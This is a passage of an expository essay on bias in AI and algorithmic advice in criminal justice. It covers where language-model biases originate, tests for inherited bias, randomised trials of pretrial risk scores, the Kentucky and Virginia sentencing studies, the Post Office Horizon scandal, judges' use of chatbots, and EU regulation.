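A model's errors last longer when outcomes are missing. If a bail model wrongly rates one group as dangerous and judges jail its members, the new data will include few or no released members whose behavior could show that the model was wrong.

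### Where general language models get their shortcuts

The split into bias and noise does not directly explain the shortcuts of GPT and Claude, because they did not learn to sentence burglars by matching a court's record. Companies build them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from instructions paired with good answers, and usually also from ratings of its own answers. A shortcut could come from either stage.

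Early evidence pointed to fine-tuning as a source of bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that models showed stronger cognitive biases after fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that the instruction examples and human ratings might contain similar questions with biased answers, but they could not rule out that the biases already existed and fine-tuning only made them visible.

Some of the same researchers then separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instruction examples. One collection covered more than 1,000 language tasks, and the other consisted of conversations. They ran each combination three times with different random starting points and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Each score compared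 a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing a trigger for the bias. For anchoring, the trigger was a preliminary question, such as whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether models' biases come from pretraining or from instruction examples by comparing the bias scores of models that shared one or the other. They used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction examples 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

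One bias shows how pretraining and fine-tuning work together. On a test of whether a believable conclusion affects a model's logic, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, so fine-tuning brought out strong tendencies in opposite directions. When the researchers swapped the instruction examples, most T5 versions still scored above zero and most OLMo versions still scored below it.

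Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than the choice of instruction examples, but 0.104 is a low score on a scale that goes up to 1, and most of the variation between models comes from something else. The two models differ in architecture as well as training text, so the experiment does not prove that human writing is the cause. It also used small, old models and left out training on human ratings, a method companies now use heavily.

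The simple idea that models copy biases from their training text doesn't fit every result. In *The Bias is in the Details*, larger models were often less biased than small ones, though they reproduce human text better. Hu and colleagues found that a model's country of origin made no significant difference to its fairness on Chinese criminal cases, which might be expected if developers in different countries train on much the same text. Some evidence supports the conjecture that models overestimate dramatic events because people write about them more. *Instructed to Bias* cites research in which pretrained models gave more weight to rare actions than to common ones, apparently because people seldom write about ordinary actions.

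General models also have leanings that courts lack. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the human decisions in 150 Israeli parole cases. The models agreed with 56% to 68% of the decisions and consistently leaned more towards rehabilitation than the human decision-makers did. They cannot have copied that leaning from decisions that lacked it. It may come from fine-tuning that rewards helpful and encouraging answers, or from the many texts that favour second chances, but the study tested neither explanation.

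### When an alleged bias is a reasonable answer

Researchers need to check that an apparent bias is a real one before asking where it came from. *The Bias is in the Details* gives an example of each bias it tests, and some are more convincing than others. In the example for framing, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second is a clear mistake, because the first succeeds 89% of the time.

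The researchers' example of representativeness treats a sound inference from clothing as a bias. You meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and have to say who the therapist is. The researchers count choosing the person in the shirt as biased, on the ground that either is equally likely to be the therapist. But suppose half of all therapists and one electrician in twenty dress like the person in the shirt, while half of all electricians and one therapist in fifty wear overalls. The odds that the person in the shirt is the therapist are then (0.5 × 0.5) to (0.05 × 0.02), or 250 to 1, so a model that chooses that person has used the likelihood ratio correctly.

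The test for attitudes to loss has a similar weakness. It offers a choice between a guaranteed 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the researchers treat taking the 100 as biased. But someone who needs 100 coins for the bus home would be sensible to take them. The study's reported share of biased answers therefore includes some that are defensible or even right.

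More detailed prompts reduced the availability bias by up to 14.9% but increased the tendency to blame people's character for their behaviour by up to 8.8%. Whether the parole models' preference for rehabilitation is a bias depends on the purpose of parole, which courts cannot determine by testing the models.

### Tests for inherited bias

Researchers have to compare a model with a similar one that did not learn from a particular court to show that it inherited a bias from that court. The simplest way is to test a language model before and after training it on the court's judgments, using case files that differ in one irrelevant fact. Hu and colleagues have made their altered Chinese case files and code public, so developers of Chinese predictors could run this test now. An effect that appears only after the training must come from the judgments or from the way they were written up.

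The swap that Itzhak and colleagues used would give stronger evidence. Researchers could choose two courts, only one of which follows prosecutors' demands closely, and train two different language models on each court's judgments. If the demand's influence on a model depends on which court's judgments it was trained on, the model learned that influence from the judgments, whereas if it depends on which language model the researchers started with, the influence came from the original model.

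Researchers should also check that their test can find a bias they have deliberately added to the training data, because a test that misses a planted bias would probably miss a real one. For example, they could add 4 months to the sentence in every training case where the burglary happened on a Tuesday, train the model, and see whether their test detects the effect.

When courts later clear people who were convicted, their cases show where the original verdict was wrong. Researchers could give a model the file as it stood at trial, and compare how often it convicts these people with how often it convicts others found guilty of similar crimes. The file should consist of witness statements and reports from before the judgment, since the judgment's account of the facts would favour guilt. Famous cases would have to be left out, because a language model may have read how they ended. The result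 would apply mainly to murder and rape, which make up most known exonerations.

A court that already uses a model could limit that model's influence on its successor by withholding the advice in a random tenth of cases. Those decisions would show how judges decide on their own, and developers could train the next model on them alone or compare them with the rest. Defendants in that tenth would be worse off than the others if the advice is good, and better off if it is bad.

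None of these tests can detect a bias that adds the same amount to every sentence. If judges give all burglars 4 months too many, both versions of an altered file will get a sentence 4 months too long, and the extra months will cancel out when the two are compared. No later event reveals the right length for a sentence, but later events can expose a constant error in risk scores. If a model gives each of 1,000 released people a 10% risk of reoffending and only 50 reoffend, its estimates are too high, however well it ranks people by risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report this check.

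## Judges who use machine advice

Courts rarely let software decide criminal cases, so a model's errors usually affect defendants through judges who have read its output. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which every US state used some predictive algorithm in its criminal justice system.

Advice can anchor a judge, give the judge a first belief to confirm, offer protection from criticism, or correct a mistake. Suppose software rates a defendant as high risk and recommends bail of $5,000. A judge who would have set bail at $1,000 anchors on the recommendation and sets it at $3,000. A judge who starts out believing the rating sees a missed appointment in the file as defiance. A judge who had already decided on bail but feared criticism can now point to the recommendation. A judge who had overlooked two missed court dates in another county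 learns of them from the software and changes the decision for a good reason.

Researchers can't always tell from court records why machine advice changed a judge's decision. The judge may have anchored on the advice or used it to correct a mistake. Both move the decision towards the advice, but only correction makes it more accurate. If the advice gave the judge a first belief about the case, it should also change how the judge rates the other evidence. A judge may follow the advice as cover against criticism, even if it tells the judge nothing new.

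Automation bias is hard to detect for a similar reason. A judge who follows 90 of 100 recommendations may have checked every one and found most of them sound. Suppose 80 of the 100 are right. If the judge follows 72 of the right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, that is 90% of each, so the checking achieves nothing. A judge who can tell them apart might instead follow 78 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

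### Future risk and past guilt

The law treats a defendant's risk of reoffending as relevant to bail and sentence, but not as evidence that he committed the crime. US courts therefore normally keep risk reports out of the trial until after a guilty verdict. Belgium and the Netherlands don't hold separate hearings on guilt and sentence, and the report is often in the court file from the start.

De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Justice at Risk?*, tested whether a report on the accused's future risk affects the verdict. Participants read about a man accused of beating another man so badly that the victim lost the ability to speak. The accused had argued with the victim outside a bar, but said he had then gone straight home. The victim's girlfriend picked him out of a photo line-up with some hesitation. One group read nothing about his future risk, while the others read that an assessor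 had rated it low or high. The assessor was a human professional using a 20-item checklist.

| Participants | Convicted, no risk information | Convicted, low risk | Convicted, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 Belgian students | 73.2% | 70.2% | 79.3% |
| 236 Dutch students | 60.5% | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| 75 Belgians eligible for jury service | 37.0% | 50.0% | 40.9% |
| All three samples combined | 64.5% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

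All of the differences could be due to chance. In the combined figures, a high rating raised convictions by about 4 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 5-point fall to a 13-point rise. The ratings also had no detectable effect on how incriminating the Dutch students and the jury-eligible Belgians found the witnesses or the line-up, so there is no sign that a high rating acted as an initial belief.

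The Belgian students found the defendant's denial more credible after seeing a low risk rating, but only slightly less credible after seeing a high one. On a scale from 1 to 10, its credibility averaged 3.50 without risk information, 4.22 after a low rating and 3.28 after a high one. Participants who acquitted found the denial more credible than those who convicted did, but they may have adjusted their view of it to fit their verdict, as people did in the theft experiment by Engel and colleagues.

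In the second and third experiments, the wording of the low-risk report may have hidden an effect of the risk information. The assessor wrote that it was hard to understand why such a calm young man had gone mad like that. The assessor was taking his guilt for granted, and the remark appeared only in the version that should have helped him. Participants also received the risk information after all the evidence, when they may have already made up their minds. De Beuf and colleagues did not test judges, and they ask others to do so.

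### Two randomised trials of a pretrial score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors to score defendants awaiting trial, is the best-tested form of machine advice to judges. A local formula turns its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which cases came with the score. Judges had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, with or without the score, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

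In Utah, the same research group randomised by defendant. Judges decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers.

| | Dane County, without score | Dane County, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
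| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended against release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

In both Wisconsin and Utah, judges agreed with the score about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it. Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the score recommended. Seeing it made them stricter with people marked as risky and more lenient with the rest, so the overall bail rate hardly changed. Utah judges were far harsher than the score recommended, and moved closer to it mainly by releasing more people. Even then, they required bail from nearly three quarters of the people the score recommended releasing, so it is hard to call this automation bias.

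Agreement with the score doesn't show whether the judge's decisions improved. The selective labels problem arises here too, but randomisation gets round it. Suppose each of two groups has 100 defendants, and the judge releases 75 in each. Without the score, 12 of those released commit a new offence and 63 don't. With it, 10 do and 65 don't. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who wouldn't offend if released. The judge released two more of these harmless people in the second group, and so required bail from about two fewer. Researchers can therefore estimate the change in both kinds of error, releasing people who offend and requiring bail from people who wouldn't, without knowing how many harmless people are in either group.

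In Dane County, the overall error rate did not change when judges saw the score. The score's recommendations were worse than the judges' decisions, mainly because it more often recommended bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model used in place of the judge, probably one weaker than today's, also made worse decisions.

In Utah, whether the risk score improves judges' decisions depends on values as well as errors. The score estimates what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would not offend with or without bail, those whom bail would stop from offending, those whom bail would push into crime, and those who would offend either way. They find that the greater the burden one thinks bail places on the defendant or the public, the better decisions made with the score compare with judges'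 unaided decisions. Someone who thinks bail imposes almost no burden may prefer the unaided decisions.

Both trials measure how particular judges respond, and the estimated effect of a score depends on which judge reads it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) therefore used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to advice in different ways.

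### A recommendation written into Kentucky law

The trials changed the prediction and the recommendation at once, but Kentucky changed them at different times. From March 2011, the state gave each defendant up to 24 points based on 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous violent conviction added only 1. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges did not see the total, only a label of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants labelled low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those labelled high risk.

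Just before the law took effect, judges set no money bail in 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases and found that lenient decisions rose by about half. Some of that rise may have come from the risk labels, because the law also required judges to consider them, and not all judges had done so before. To estimate how often judges had already used the labels, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cutoff, so any jump in leniency there must come from the label. The jumps before and after the law implied that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the high-risk cutoff.

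The clearest cases involved minor charges against people with no risk factors. Judges already knew that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that only mistaken releases come to light, and a recommendation shifts part of the blame for them from the judge to the legislature.

Avoiding blame is a good explanation, but the same rise would occur if judges followed the recommendation simply because elected lawmakers made it. Neither explanation involves the recommendation correcting judges' mistakes, since it contained no information about these defendants. Both may also explain why the effect in Kentucky was larger than the "at most modest" effects that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report for such tools generally, since a state law carries more weight than a tool's output.

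Judges followed the recommendation unevenly. An earlier version of the study, Albright (2024), reports that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, although the two groups had received similar treatment at these risk levels before. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

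Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and the gap shrank by 75% when Albright let the estimated response vary by judge. Individual judges might therefore treat both groups alike even though the state as a whole does not. Training judges to read the label consistently for both groups would not remove a gap of that kind.

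### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just above and below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People this close to the cut-off are nearly identical, so the recommendation must have caused the difference. Still, judges gave alternatives to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

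Overall, imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because judges gave more time to high scorers and less to low scorers. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores were helping judges identify dangerous offenders, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

Judges had aims that the score did not take into account. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The use of scores made young offenders 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

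Statewide, racial gaps did not detectably change. The gaps grew in the courts that relied most on the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Lawmakers intended the scores to lengthen sentences for sex offenders, but average sentences fell, even though the scores could only lengthen the recommended range. One explanation is, again, that a low score would protect a judge who had wanted to be lenient from criticism.

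Judges also used the scores less as the years passed, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take as reassurance about automation bias. The decline shows that judges don't inevitably come to defer to the scores, but a judge who ignores half of all recommendations may be ignoring the sound ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict who will misbehave before trial.

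Machine advice can correct human decisions outside the courts. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with child protection workers who decide which reports of harm to investigate. Access to an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children and may have removed them, though the estimates are imprecise. Like the Utah judges, the workers had been intervening in cases where the score gave little reason to intervene.

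### Accounting software that courts believed

Judges overrode risk scores freely because they see predicting a defendant's behaviour as part of their own job. British courts treated the output of Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, very differently. The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of those branches, soon reported losses they could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, including some prosecuted by other authorities.

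Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The change was intended to save prosecutors from having to prove that every cash register and breathalyser was working properly.

The presumption that a computer works correctly is reasonable for a device that rarely fails, but it does not account for the base rate of faults. Suppose that in one year 20 branches show a loss because someone stole and 50 because of a software fault. The probability that a given loss came from theft is then 20 in 70, or 29%, but a court that assumes there are no faults treats the loss as near-proof of theft. To challenge that assumption, a defendant needed records of other errors, which the Post Office and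 Fujitsu held. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers had asked for such records at trial without success.

Each court also saw one branch at a time, so no trial considered that hundreds of people with clean records had apparently started stealing after the same software arrived. That pattern would have been strong evidence of a fault. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no court tested the evidence against them.

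The correction began with a civil claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained errors that could create false losses, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose the problems. Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024, when the first of those people had been convicted more than twenty years earlier.

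The presumption remained in place after the scandal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the law should treat software evidence differently. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) still see a need for clear guidance on how courts should assess such evidence.

Calder and colleagues list 15 police tasks that language models could take on within five years, such as translating interviews or turning them into witness statements. Some forces are already testing such uses. If a model adds a detail to a statement, a weak case may look strong enough to prosecute. If the defence spots the addition, a truthful witness may lose credibility. A judge might not know that software was used to produce the statement, and would then have no reason to check it.

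### What judges do with language models

Judges have also started to use language models. In a survey published in 2024 by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, 44% of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had provided guidelines or training. In a 2026 survey by researchers at Northwestern University, more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Most of the judges the researchers contacted did not reply, and those who did may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

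Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one draft and a law clerk had used Perplexity on the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. This is a clear case of automation bias among the staff, who trusted the software before the judges saw the text, and the judges then trusted the staff.

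A British tax judge, Christopher McNall, used Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 to summarise the documents in a dispute he was deciding without a hearing. He disclosed this in his decision and said he had checked the summaries and decided the case himself.

McNall's use of AI fits the guidance for judges in England and Wales, last updated in October 2025. The guidance accepts AI for summarising text and administrative work, advises against using it for legal research or analysis, and makes judges personally responsible for what they publish. It doesn't generally require them to disclose how they prepared a judgment. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating decisions to AI and says users should verify its output and consider whether to disclose its use.

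Guidance of this kind works better against invented quotations, which anyone can look up, than against summaries that are accurate but incomplete. If a summary gives the prosecution's account three paragraphs and the alibi one sentence, the judge may form a first belief from it and read the full file, if at all, with that belief in mind. The trials in Wisconsin and Utah tested scores, so they can't show how strongly a summary affects a judge.

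### How the EU classes these tools

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, is not in that class. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts connected to a crime.

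Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, keep logs, and design them so that a person can oversee them. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to recognise automation bias. A general chatbot that a judge opens on a laptop is harder to classify, because a system's risk class depends on the supplier's intended use.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

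### Which safeguards researchers have tested

| Safeguard | Effect it should limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides before seeing the advice | Anchoring, first belief | Laboratory tests on lay people |
| Court withholds risk information until after the verdict | First belief | De Beuf and colleagues' experiments, without judges |
| Software gives a prediction but no recommendation | Cover | Kentucky, before and after the 2011 law |
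| Software shows its reasons or error rate | Automation bias | Proposed, not tried in court |
| Court discloses the tool to both sides | Errors that nobody challenges | No experiment; the Post Office cases show the harm of secrecy |

Judges who decide before seeing a machine's advice are better protected from bad advice, but they also benefit less from good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges may also defend an answer once they have written it down, just as the language model changed its answer much less often when its earlier choice was visible. Deciding first suits sentencing better than bail, because a judge can adjust a sentence from 24 months to 26 but has few options between granting and refusing bail.

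The evidence of harm is weakest for showing judges risk reports before the verdict, since the reports did not detectably change verdicts. Withholding them until after the verdict is still worthwhile, because they have no proper use in deciding guilt and a court that already holds separate hearings on guilt and sentence loses nothing by waiting. Belgium and the Netherlands would need a second hearing or a second file, and better evidence from judges would help to decide whether that is worthwhile. In the United States, plea bargaining weakens the rule because prosecutors and defence lawyers may see a risk report while they negotiate.

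In Kentucky, judges who saw only a risk label used it, but they became much more lenient once the state also recommended how to act on it. Whether to include a recommendation depends on what the court wants. A recommendation will move judges further than a label alone, in the direction its designers chose, and judges will follow it unevenly.

Neither randomised trial tested whether explanations help judges use machine advice. In Utah, judges saw either the score with its nine inputs and the past events behind them, or nothing. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, propose attaching an error rate to every prediction and returning the case to the judge without a recommendation when the uncertainty is too high. This would be useful for the many "high risk" people who never offend, but it would not catch confident mistakes like Jev's on the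 conjunction problem.

Telling judges about these dangers is probably the least effective option. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025) reviews 38 studies of ways to reduce prejudice in decisions by professionals or people playing their role. Changes to the procedure, such as fixed criteria or control over what information people see, consistently worked better than attempts to change attitudes or raise awareness. Most of the studies used simulated decisions. The review also left out anchoring and confirmation bias, so it supports procedural safeguards for machine advice only by analogy.

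Unlike the other safeguards, disclosure relies on the parties rather than on the judge's self-control. A defence lawyer who knows that a summary came from a model can compare it with the file, and one who has a system's error logs can show that a loss has an innocent explanation. Both tasks take time and money, which public defenders often lack. The logs must also exist, so a court would have to require them in the contract when it buys a tool.
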